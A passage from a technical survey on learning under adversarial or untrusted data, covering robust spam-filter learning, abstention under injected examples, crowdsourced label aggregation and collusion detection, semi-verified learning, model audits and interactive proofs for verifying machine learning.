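The argument applies to each possible sample separately, so it holds however many examples the adversary adds, however it chooses them, and whether or not they resemble normal mail. The learner doesn't have to work out which examples the adversary added. The lemma also covers an attacker who knows the test message, because if the learner classifies that message correctly after training on the honest data, it will still do so after the attacker adds any correctly labeled examples.

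The narrowest-range filter is insertion-stable because it is a case of the Closure algorithm, which calls a message spam only if every rule that fits the data does. The target rule always fits correctly labelled data, so Closure never blocks wanted mail, and the only errors it makes are missed spam. Adding correctly labelled examples can only reduce these errors, because fewer rules then fit the data and more messages are spam under all the remaining rules. Closure also covers the threshold filter that puts its cut-off at the lowest reported score and the twenty-feature filter that starts by calling everything wanted and drops requirements.

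An insertion-stable learner can still be inaccurate. For example, a filter that never blocks anything is insertion-stable because its errors never change. Closure is accurate when the class is intersection-closed, which means that for any two rules in the class, some rule in the class marks as spam exactly the messages that both mark as spam. Score ranges and lists of required features both qualify, since two ranges overlap in a range and two lists combine into one list. For such classes, Johny combines the lemma with Hanneke's bound for honest data to get an expected error below (21d + 34)/n. For score ranges, this bound is 76/n, or 0.76% with 10,000 honest messages.

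The dimensions used so far don't predict which classes are safe. Ranges on a continuum have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so a teacher who chooses everything can force mistakes for ever, but insertions into an honest sample do no harm at all. Johny also compares two classes whose VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 2. In one, at most two senders are spammers. Closure flags only senders it has seen send spam, and its error stays below 76/n. The other is a class that Mehrotra built from finite geometries, on which every learner's error can reach log(en)/(30n), where e is about 2.718. (At any realistic n the second number is the smaller of the two, because the constants are loose. The separation concerns how fast the errors fall as n grows.)

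The lemma can't be used to tell when a class has no suitable learner. Johny lists linear rules as an open case, but a result by Blum and colleagues implies that no insertion-stable learner can do well on them for every source of mail. An insertion-stable learner with low error on honest data would have an equally low attackable rate, which they proved impossible for linear rules with two or more features. It is still unknown whether linear rules incur the logarithmic penalty when the adversary can't see the test message.

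### Learners that may decline to answer

In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a model in which a learner, such as a mail filter, can abstain. Messages arrive one at a time, and each is either an honest random draw or one that the adversary injected. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. It is penalized for every wrong prediction, but for abstaining only on honest messages. It never finds out which messages were honest.

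If the learner knows the distribution of honest mail, letting it abstain makes thresholds easy to learn again. At any point, the cut-offs that fit the data form a range. Let p be the share of honest mail that scores in this range, and suppose a million messages arrive in total.

1. While p is above one in a million, the filter predicts the label that would leave the larger share of p in doubt if it were true. If the prediction is wrong, p falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times.
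2. Once p is one in a million or less, the filter abstains on every message in the range. Honest messages land there so rarely that it expects to pay for at most one abstention.

The adversary can inject as many messages as it likes. Without abstention, it could have forced a mistake on every one of them.

Goel and colleagues gave a learner of this kind for every class with finite VC dimension d. In place of p, it uses the probability ρₖ that the surviving rules can label k fresh honest messages in every possible way. It follows one of these probabilities at a time, starting with k = d, and makes at most on the order of d² log T mistakes over T messages. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, lowered this to the order of d log T. They combine the probabilities into a single measure of the remaining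 uncertainty, the sum of βᵏρₖ for k from 0 to d, where β is a number the learner chooses. Every mistake cuts this sum by at least a quarter. It starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

d log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

Over T messages, an average of at most 2T/β abstentions count against the learner. For a million messages and β = T, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes when d = 1 and an average of at most two such abstentions.

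A mail provider will rarely know the honest distribution, since its logs include the injected mail. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that for one class with d = 1, the mistakes and charged abstentions of any learner without this knowledge add up to at least the order of √T, or about 1,000 in a million messages.

In this construction, possible messages form a tree, and each rule marks the messages along one path from the top as spam. The million messages arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws from about 1,000 branches below one point on the correct rule's path, and only one of those branches is spam. One block, chosen at random, is honest, and the adversary injects the other 999, drawing them in exactly the same way. If the learner abstains on a message, that message is honest with probability 1/1,000. If it calls a new message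 wanted, it is wrong with probability about 1/1,000. The two choices therefore carry about the same risk, and finding the spam branch in one block does not help with the next.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, showed that if the adversary fixes its injections in advance, every class with finite VC dimension still allows a total of mistakes and charged abstentions that grows more slowly than T. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off for this case. For any α from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its charged abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better. With d = 1 and a million messages, ignoring constants, a filter could make 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 charged abstentions, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 charged abstentions. Essentially the same guarantee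 holds if the learner sees no label after it abstains.

Edelman and Goel also gave a learner for linear rules with two features. Its total error is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even though no learner can keep the attackable rate of these rules low. This is possible partly because the learner can abstain, and partly because their measure adds up errors over the whole stream. An adversary that injects thousands of messages to spoil one prediction therefore adds only one mistake to the total. For someone who cares about that one message, the earlier impossibility result still applies.

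Closure, halving and the abstaining filter for thresholds all permanently discard a rule once a single example contradicts it. This is safe only while every label is true, because one false label can eliminate the target.

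## Judging labels by who supplied them

Most of the guarantees so far ignore who supplied each example. A mail provider, however, usually knows which account filed each report. If each account files enough reports, using this information can bring the error well below the lower bounds that apply without it, because an account whose reports do substantial damage also looks unlike the others.

### Why harmful sources stand out

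Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider a phone keyboard that learns from its users which word people mean when they mistype one. Each user types too little for the keyboard to learn from them alone, and a few may want to embarrass its maker. The keyboard has to estimate how likely each word is from k samples per user, when a fraction α of the users are malicious and may choose their samples after seeing everyone else's.

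Suppose a typo has two possible meanings, honest users intend each of them half the time, and each user supplies 100 samples. By chance, most honest users will have meant the first word between 40% and 60% of the time. If 10% of users are malicious and always send the first word, they raise its overall share from 50% to 55%. But an honest user would practically never mean the same word all 100 times, so the keyboard can discard these users. If the malicious users instead send the first word 60% of the time, they are hard to distinguish from honest users, but they raise its overall share only to 51%.

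More generally, the share in k honest samples varies by about 1/√k, so malicious users who stay within that range can shift the average by about α/√k. Qiao and Valiant proved that a learner can achieve an error of this order. For α = 10% and k = 100, that is about 1%, compared with about 10% if the learner pools the samples and forgets who sent them. (Both figures leave out constants.)

No learner can do much better. Suppose the true share is either 49.65% or 50.35%. An honest user's count out of 100 has almost the same distribution in both cases, and the malicious tenth of users can choose their counts to cancel the remaining difference. The data then look the same in both cases, so the learner's estimate is off by at least 0.35 points in one of them, even with infinitely many users. More samples per user would help, because the honest counts would differ more clearly between the two cases.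 Variation among honest users increases the error, because malicious users can hide in it too.

Qiao and Valiant's proof covers only values of α below 1/900. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) allows up to 40% of users to be malicious, with an error of order α√(ln(1/α)/k), or 1.5% in the example. The method compares each user's share with the median user's. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the user receives a penalty equal to the gap squared, and the method removes users until the total penalty is small. The proof uses very conservative constants, so with 100 samples per user, a gap has to exceed 68 points to count, and the method would remove nobody in the example. With 10,000 samples per user, the threshold is 6.8 points.

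### Learning a rule from many users

The same idea works for spam filters. Jain and Orlitsky show that a learner can come within the same order of error of the best rule in any class with finite VC dimension. They also give a fast algorithm for filters that block a limited number of score ranges.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can reach any accuracy as long as fewer than half the sources are malicious and each source supplies enough examples. Knowing who supplied each label also helps against the two-message attack on a pooled training set. Suppose ten users supply 100 messages each, and the disputed message v makes up 11.1% of honest mail. The nine honest users together supply about 100 correctly labelled copies of v, and the malicious tenth user supplies 100 copies with the false label.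 The vote on v is tied if every copy counts as a vote, but nine to one for the correct label if each user gets one vote.

For each pair of users, Konstantinov and colleagues' learner finds the rule in the class whose training error differs most between the two users' examples. Here the true rule makes no mistakes on any honest user's messages and disagrees with every label the malicious user supplied, so the difference between an honest user and the malicious one is 100 percentage points. The learner trusts a user if this largest difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other users. It then runs ERM on the trusted users' examples.

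Honest users pass this test because their examples come from the same source and so resemble one another. A malicious user can pass only if their examples resemble those of at least half of the other users, at least one of whom must be honest. Every rule then has nearly the same training error on the malicious user's examples as on that honest user's, so including the malicious user's examples does little harm.

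With n honest users, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most the order of 1/√(nk) + α/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know α. Learning alone gives an excess error of order 1/√k, so an honest user with 100 messages does better by joining such a pool, even though some of the others are malicious.

The guarantee no longer holds if the learner merges the data before training. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any such learner, there is a source of mail on which its error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20, however much data it has. For α = 10%, this threshold is 1.4%.

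Adding users does not make up for having little data from each one. Suppose 1,000 users supply 100 messages each, 100 of the users are malicious, and v makes up only 0.11% of mail. The 900 honest users supply about 100 copies of v in total. Each malicious user supplies one copy with the false label and 99 ordinary messages. The labels on v are tied again, and no user looks unusual. With ten times as many users, both sides would supply ten times as many copies, and the tie would remain. But with ten times as many messages per user, each malicious user would need about ten copies to keep the labels tied, while an honest user would have about one. The unavoidable error therefore shrinks as k grows, and Konstantinov and colleagues prove that it is at least of order α/k.

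If half or more of the users are malicious, the learner can't tell from the reports alone which group is honest, so it needs some labels it can trust.

### Combining several answers to the same question

On crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers pay many people small sums for short tasks. A customer who wants reliable labels can ask several workers about the same message and combine their answers.

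The simplest way to combine several workers' labels is a majority vote. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and they err independently. All three are right on 32.4% of messages, the best worker and exactly one other are right on 43.2%, and only the two weaker workers are right on 3.6%. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best worker alone.

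Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, cite a result that the best rule for independent workers of known accuracy is a weighted vote. With two possible labels, a worker who is right with probability p gets the weight

ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that the worker is right. The best worker's weight is 2.20, and the other two have 0.41 each. Together they can't outvote the best worker, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. It would take six such workers to overrule the best one. If the best worker says "spam" and the other two say "wanted", the odds of spam are 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4 to 1, provided that half of all mail is spam.

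A worker who answers at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. If the customer knew that a spammer always lied, the spammer's labels would be as useful as those of a perfectly honest worker.

Usually the customer doesn't know how accurate anyone is. Dawid and Skene published the standard solution in 1979. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, describe the model, which gives each worker a table of how often that worker gives each answer for each true label. This table, the confusion matrix, can describe a worker who never flags wanted mail but misses half the spam. The algorithm can start from the majority's labels and a first estimate of each table based on them. It then alternates between two steps:

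1. Assume that the tables are correct, and calculate the probability that each message is spam.
2. Assume that those probabilities are correct, and re-estimate every worker's table and the overall share of spam.

This procedure is called expectation maximisation (EM). It always settles on some solution, but not necessarily the best one.

In the example, the best worker agrees with the majority 82% of the time and the other two 76% of the time, so the algorithm uses these rates as its first estimates of their accuracy. When the best worker disagrees with both of the others, the algorithm initially estimates a 31% chance that the best worker is right, while the true chance is 80%. The estimate rises with each round and passes 50% in the sixth, when the algorithm starts choosing the best worker's label in these cases. With unlimited data, the estimated accuracies approach 90% and 60%. The algorithm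 works without verified labels because accurate workers agree with others more often.

### When workers make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model and the log-odds weights both assume that workers err independently. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) formally states this condition as independence of the answers given the true label. If we know that a message is spam, learning that one worker got it wrong must not change the probability that another did.

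Copying breaks this assumption. Suppose one of the two 60% workers copies the other. They always agree, so they form the majority on every message. The algorithm estimates that both are right 100% of the time and that the best worker, who agrees with them on 58% of messages, is right 58% of the time. More rounds don't change these estimates, because they fit the data perfectly, and the final labels are right 60% of the time.

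Colluding workers can exploit this. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 workers who sorted 5,000 items into three categories. The adversaries among them agreed on wrong answers for half the items and answered the rest correctly. As the share of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method quickly fell to 50%, while majority voting's fell more gradually.

Workers can make the same mistakes without conspiring if they consult the same language model. Nearly a third of about 800 users of Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, said they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that using language models can make workers' output more alike. If two workers submit the same model's answers, their votes are as redundant as in the copying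 example.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

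At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The majority was right on 72% of the items, compared with about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

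Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In a test of 15 models on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The 15 models' majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

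Some newer methods model the dependence between judges instead of assuming they are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. If that tendency is the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlation. If it differs, the level of agreement is also evidence about the true label. In an extreme case, many judges toss separate coins on harmless comments but all follow a single toss on toxic ones. Each judge is right only half the time, so a weighted vote is no better than chance, but near-unanimity in either direction indicates a toxic comment. The method outperformed the classical ones on three real datasets of relevance, toxicity and summary judgments.

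*JABER* (2026) describes another recent method, CARE, as separating the quality of an answer from factors that sway several models at once. Kohli credits CARE with reducing aggregation error by up to 25%. *AGORA* (2026) addresses a weakness in Dawid and Skene's model, which sorts items into fixed classes and is therefore wrong when the quality being judged is continuous. Given enough items, AGORA's method provably beats a plain average wherever Dawid and Skene's does.

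### Finding colluders in the pattern of agreement

Methods designed for adversaries look at how often each pair of workers agrees. Define a worker's skill as s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For two independent workers and two possible labels,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

In the example, the best worker agrees with each of the other two on 58% of messages, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The products of their skills, taken in pairs, are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the best worker's skill is √(0.16 × 0.16/0.04) = 0.8, or 90% accuracy.

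With many workers, these products form a rank-one matrix, a table that a single list of skills determines completely. The customer can therefore work out the skills even if many pairs of workers never saw the same message. An adversary can put arbitrary numbers in one row and column of the table. For each worker, Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm estimates skill separately from each co-worker, discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest and repeats. F is an upper limit on the number of adversaries among any worker's co-workers.

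If the customer pairs workers at random, the share of adversaries that this method is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks extremely slowly as the crowd grows. Ma and Olshevsky put it at about 16% for a crowd of 10 billion. They also planted adversaries in 17 real datasets, and their method had the lowest error on 16 of them. On several large datasets, it still worked when nearly half the workers were corrupted. Without planted adversaries, other methods did better on some of the datasets.

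Traganitis and Giannakis extended the approach to full confusion matrices. With two labels, the agreement rates among honest workers are combinations of at most four basic patterns, while the rates among colluders generally don't fit this structure. Their algorithm splits the workers into two groups on this basis and treats the larger as honest. In the simulation where Dawid and Skene's method failed, it identified the adversaries almost perfectly.

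The algorithm did worse when the adversaries imitated honest workers' errors and colluded on only a few items. It put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries. The trade-off is the same as with the keyboard, in that adversaries who do little overall damage are hard to detect. Limited overall damage is not reassuring when a spammer wants only one message mislabelled.

A customer with only one question can't calculate agreement rates. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) covers this case, assuming that all honest experts are equally accurate, though possibly correlated, and that at most k experts are adversaries. It proves that discarding the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest is optimal if the adversaries' share is small enough and the penalty is proportional to the size of the error. For example, if seven of ten experts say "spam"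 and two may be adversaries, five of the six remaining reports say "spam", so the estimated probability of spam is 83%. The loss the adversaries cause depends on their share of the panel, not on the panel's size.

### One person with many accounts

All these methods count sources, so they fail if one person can pose as many sources. Suppose 900 honest users face a spammer with 901 accounts that all behave alike. Each false account resembles 900 of the other 1,800 accounts, exactly half, so Konstantinov and colleagues' test accepts it. Each honest account resembles only 899, so the test rejects it. The learner then trains on the spammer's data alone.

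Ma and Olshevsky name fake accounts as a particular concern for review sites such as Yelp, where business owners have a motive to skew the ratings. Labelling platforms may have the same problem. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a short survey run on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with about 50 participants on each. The researchers' checks flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using language models, against 8% on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, 20 of 49 participants (40.8%) also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were coordinating. No Prolific participants had closely related addresses.

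If one person controlled all 20 accounts, they would have 41% of the votes despite being only one of 30 people. A customer could cut that share to 3% by counting each group of neighbouring addresses as a single source. But this would also merge honest colleagues on the same office network, and would miss someone who bought accounts on the black market and spread them over unrelated addresses.

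## What a few trusted labels can buy

Suppose only a quarter of the accounts that report mail are honest and the true cut-off is 0.5. A spammer controls the other accounts and splits them into three equal groups, which label mail exactly as honest users would if the cut-off were 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. The data now fit all four cut-offs equally well, so whichever one the learner picks, any of the other three could be the true one. In general, if a fraction α of the data is honest, an attacker who controls the rest can make about 1/α answers look equally plausible. To tell which answer is correct, the learner needs some verified labels, which it has checked itself or obtained from a source it trusts.

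### A short list instead of one answer

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked in *Learning from Untrusted Data* whether this kind of symmetry is the only obstacle. If it is, a learner could still produce a short list of answers and guarantee that at least one is good. This is list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008. In the example, the list contains four cut-offs and never needs more, because each candidate needs the support of a quarter of the accounts and each account supports only one.

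Individual data points are harder to sort into groups. Charikar and colleagues' basic example is estimating an average, such as the average feature scores of wanted mail, when a fraction α of the points are honest and the rest can be anything. If the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, their algorithm returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is within about σ/√α of the true average, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 10%, that distance is about 3.2σ, regardless of how many features each message has.

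An error of this size is natural, because a tenth of the honest points can lie 3.2σ from the true average without exceeding the limit on their spread (0.1 × 3.2² is about 1). If the adversary imitates that tenth, the learner may mistake the imitation for the whole honest group.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, recount a counting argument for why the list can be short. Each candidate average needs support from a fraction α of the data points, and candidates that are far apart share few of those points. If at least half of the points supporting each candidate support no other, each candidate has at least α/2 of the data to itself, so there are at most 2/α candidates.

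Charikar and colleagues' algorithm, like the methods for judging sources, relies on the fact that false points that shift the estimate a lot also stand out. It minimises an objective whose value would be low if all the data were honest. If the value is high, the algorithm uses the solution to identify the points responsible and removes them. It can then improve its estimates by looking for clusters in the data and running again on each one.

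### Choosing from the list

In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues also introduced, the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a small number of verified examples. It uses the untrusted data to make a list of m candidates, then uses the verified examples to choose among them. The number of verified examples needs to grow only with log m.

The formula for learning from a finite class shows why when it is applied to the list instead of the whole class. If a list of ten filters includes one that is always right, 139 verified labels are enough to find a filter with an error of at most 5%, with 99% confidence. Doubling the list adds only 14 labels. Without the list, the twenty-feature filter needed 532 honest labels for the same guarantee.

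The conversion also works in reverse. If k verified examples are enough to learn a rule, a learner with none can draw k examples from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, all k examples are genuine with probability α^k, so about (1/α)^k attempts should produce a list that contains a good rule. For α = 25% and k = 5, that is 1,024 attempts.

A few verified examples can only find the best answer on the list, and for years even the best answer was crude. When the honest data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, all earlier algorithms had an error of at least the order of √log(1/α). No algorithm can avoid this if the length of its list is polynomial in 1/α. In 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can reach any error ε. The necessary and sufficient length is

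L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. It doesn't depend on the number of features. Choosing from the list takes on the order of (log L)/ε² trusted points.

Suppose α = 25% and ε = 0.5. Leaving out constants, the list has about 2,200 candidates, and 31 trusted points are enough to choose one. Estimating an average over 1,000 features to the same accuracy with trusted points alone would take about 4,000 of them. At ε = 0.1, however, the list has more than 10^83 candidates. The untrusted data the algorithm needs also grows exponentially with the length of the list, so even 2,200 candidates are too many in practice.

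### Raters who are mostly hostile

Suppose a mail provider wants to recommend the best newsletters and asks users to rate them, but most raters work for the publishers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied this problem with n raters and n items, each with an unknown quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the provider's own on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude, with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

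Each rater judges up to k randomly assigned newsletters, and the provider judges k₀ itself. It wants to find the best fraction β. With probability 99%, it can choose a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set, provided that

- k is at least of order 1/(βα³ε⁴), and
- k₀ is at least of order ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

Neither number depends on n. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the provider wants the best fifth of the newsletters, and ε is 0.1, then, leaving out constants, the provider has to judge about 2,800 newsletters and each rater about 6 million, whether there are ten million newsletters or a billion. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for each rater is probably higher than necessary. The provider's number is close to the minimum, which is of order 1/(βε²), or 500 here.

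The provider only has to choose among groups of raters, so its work doesn't grow. The reliable raters roughly agree on which newsletters are best, so they form one group of size αn, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups that large. The provider can rate a random sample of newsletters itself and compare each group's favourites with those ratings. Without them, it couldn't distinguish the reliable raters from hostile raters who gave the same ratings with the newsletters' names shuffled.

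Finding the groups is harder, because two raters who each see a tiny part of a huge collection will usually have no newsletter in common. In a complete table of ratings, each rater would have a row with a 1 for each favourite. The reliable raters' rows would all be the same, so that part of the table would have rank one, like the agreement table for independent workers. The algorithm looks for the table that best fits the observed ratings while limiting its nuclear norm, a quantity that stays small when many rows follow a few patterns. It also limits every row to the same number of favourites. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the newsletters would have more influence than an honest rater who liked only a tenth.

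Each rater's work stays constant only if the number of raters grows in proportion to the number of newsletters. Somebody has to look at every newsletter, so with ten newsletters per rater, each person has to do ten times as much work as with one. The provider should also make its own ratings after everyone else has finished, so that hostile raters can't adapt to them.

With a very large crowd, each rater can do much less. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered yes-or-no questions, with r random items for each rater. If good raters get each item wrong with probability p, the provider can recover almost all the answers as long as the fraction of good raters is above

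1/(2 − 2p)^r.

For ten items and no mistakes, the threshold is 1/1,024. With a 10% error rate, it is about 1/357.

There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. If more than one in 1,024 raters is good and makes no mistakes, the correct set of answers is more common than average among people who saw the same ten items. At least one other set must then be less common than average, so the provider can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten items leaves a collection of possible worlds with a VC dimension below ten, because no ten items can still have every combination of answers. The number of verified answers needed to identify a world close to the true one is then limited and doesn't depend on the number of items. If exactly one in 1,024 raters is good, the others can make all 1,024 sets of answers equally common, and the data contain no information about which is correct.

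The drawback is that enough raters have to see each possible group of ten items, which takes on the order of n^10 raters for n items, or 10^30 raters for 1,000 items.

### Learning a filter from a hostile crowd

A majority can be wrong without being malicious. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania; the capital is Harrisburg. Zeng and Shen study how to learn a rule that also works on new messages when a majority of the crowd may be adversaries. The remaining fraction α are good workers, whose error rate on any message is at most η. The learner can show the same message to many workers and can occasionally ask a trusted expert.

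Suppose α is 20% and η is 1%. On average, at least 99% of the good workers label a given message correctly, and they make up 19.8% of the crowd. A wrong answer can therefore have the support of at most 80.2%. This gives the learner two cases:

1. If more than 80.2% of workers agree on a label, the label is correct, and the learner can use it without asking the expert.
2. If fewer agree, more than 19.8% of the crowd supports each answer. The learner asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong, which removes at least 19.8% of the crowd but only about 1% of the good workers.

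Adversaries lose accounts when they lie together, and if they avoid doing so, the correct label wins. After one such check, good workers make up at least 24.7% of those who remain. If the learner recalculates the threshold each time, this minimum rises to 32% after the second check, 47% after the third and 87% after the fourth.

Zeng and Shen prove that, if η is below α/16, an efficient algorithm can use this idea to reach any target error. It works for any class with finite VC dimension that an efficient learner can learn from clean labels. The number of expert labels depends on α but not on the size of the training set, and the crowd supplies only a constant multiple of the labels needed to learn from clean data. In practice, the learner mainly needs to be able to send the same message to many workers and keep track of them. A mail provider can't easily do that with spam reports, because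 users choose what to report.

### Auditing a finished model

A learner can also use verified labels after training, to check a model that it bought or trained on doubtful data. It draws n fresh messages at random, labels them itself and counts the model's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

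n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner needs ln(40)/0.005, or 738 verified labels. Getting within one point takes 18,445. These numbers don't depend on the model or on who supplied the other labels, so 738 is enough for a threshold filter or a huge neural network, whether the supplier is an honest seller or a spammer.

The provider must finalize the model before anyone who influences it sees the audit messages. A provider that tests 100 versions of a filter on the same messages and keeps the best needs 1,659 labels for the same guarantee, because any of the 100 results could be misleading. The labels must also come from someone other than the suppliers of the training data, or the audit may repeat their errors.

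Even a perfect audit gives only an average. If a kind of mail makes up 0.1% of the total, there is a 48% chance that 738 random messages will include none of it. An auditor who knows which kind matters can sample it separately, but can't do this for a planted message that only the attacker knows about. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the separate problem of trusting a model's answer on a particular input.

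An audit also can't show whether a better rule exists. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who wants $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can confirm the 80% but can't tell whether it is the best anyone could do on this data or a poor result. If the buyer knows that some rule in the class is perfect, any substantial error is a reason to reject the model. Otherwise, the obvious way to find out how good the best rule is would be to collect enough data to learn it, which the buyer was trying to avoid.

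### Help from an untrusted prover

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether the seller could prove that a model is close to the best in its class. In their framework, PAC verification, a buyer with little data (the verifier) exchanges messages with a seller it doesn't trust (the prover). The verifier ends by accepting a rule or rejecting the deal. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

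- If the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a rule whose error is within ε of the best in the class.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier either rejects or ends up with such a rule.

One of their protocols, query delegation, suits a mail provider that has plenty of unlabelled mail. It assumes that every message has one true label and that an honest prover can find it.

1. The provider labels k random messages itself, where k = 4 ln(2/δ)/ε.
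2. It mixes them with a much larger number of unlabelled messages, shuffles everything and sends it to the prover without any labels.
3. The prover labels all the messages.
4. If the prover got any of the k known messages wrong, the provider rejects. Otherwise it runs ERM on all the prover's labels.

If the prover mislabels more than a fraction ε/4 of the messages, it escapes detection with probability at most e^(−εk/4), which is δ/2, because it doesn't know which messages the provider can check. If it mislabels no more than that, the false labels change the measured error of ERM's rule by at most ε/4 and that of the best rule by at most another ε/4. Sampling error adds at most ε/4 for each rule, so ERM's rule is at most ε worse than the best one.

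For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the provider has to label 424 messages, whatever the class. Learning without help takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels, or about 400,000 for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. The prover has to label several million, because the protocol estimates errors more precisely. Employers use the same method when they hide questions with known answers among a crowd worker's tasks, sometimes to decide the worker's pay.

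A prover that mislabels 0.1% of the messages still has a 65% chance of passing all 424 checks, and it could put every false label on the kind of mail it wants to get through.

In other protocols, the prover sends evidence that no rule in the class can do much better. Suppose a seller offers a threshold filter that blocks messages scoring 0.6 or more and has an error of 15%. Half of its mistakes are spam it misses and half are wanted messages it blocks, so each kind makes up 7.5% of all mail. A filter with a higher cut-off would still miss all of that spam, and one with a lower cut-off would still block all of those wanted messages. Every threshold filter therefore has an error of at least 7.5%, so the seller's filter has at most twice the error of the best one.

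A buyer could work this out alone for a single cut-off. For rules that combine d cut-offs, the prover has to supply d pieces of evidence of this kind, but the verifier can check them all together by testing whether the mistakes are distributed as the prover reported. For a fixed accuracy, this test takes on the order of √d labelled examples, while learning takes on the order of d.

Not every class allows such savings. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which verification needs about as many examples as learning, if the verifier must output a rule from the class. According to Shafer, he and Mutreja proved in 2023 that verifying any class takes at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 5%, that is about 13,000. Query delegation doesn't contradict this limit, because the provider also draws many unlabelled messages.

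A prover can also make a hard learning problem easy. Parity rules are hard to learn when labels are randomly flipped, but fast methods exist if the learner can choose which messages to have labelled. In another of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the verifier asks the prover to label the messages that such a method needs, and designs its requests so that it already knows the answers to a random subset. This works when all combinations of features are equally common.

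*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the data the verifier needs. If a rule depends on only j of a message's features, the verifier needs on the order of 2^j random examples, however many features there are in total. This result, too, assumes that all combinations of features are equally common. The paper also shows that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class. Researchers therefore concentrate on protocols that an honest prover can carry out in a reasonable time.

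### Two competing provers

The verifier can save even more if it can consult two provers with opposing interests. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) assume that at least one prover is honest, though the learner doesn't know which. Their learner has to choose the better of two finished models. They have in mind cases where every label is expensive. For example, testing a prediction about how proteins interact may require making the proteins and imaging them in a laboratory.

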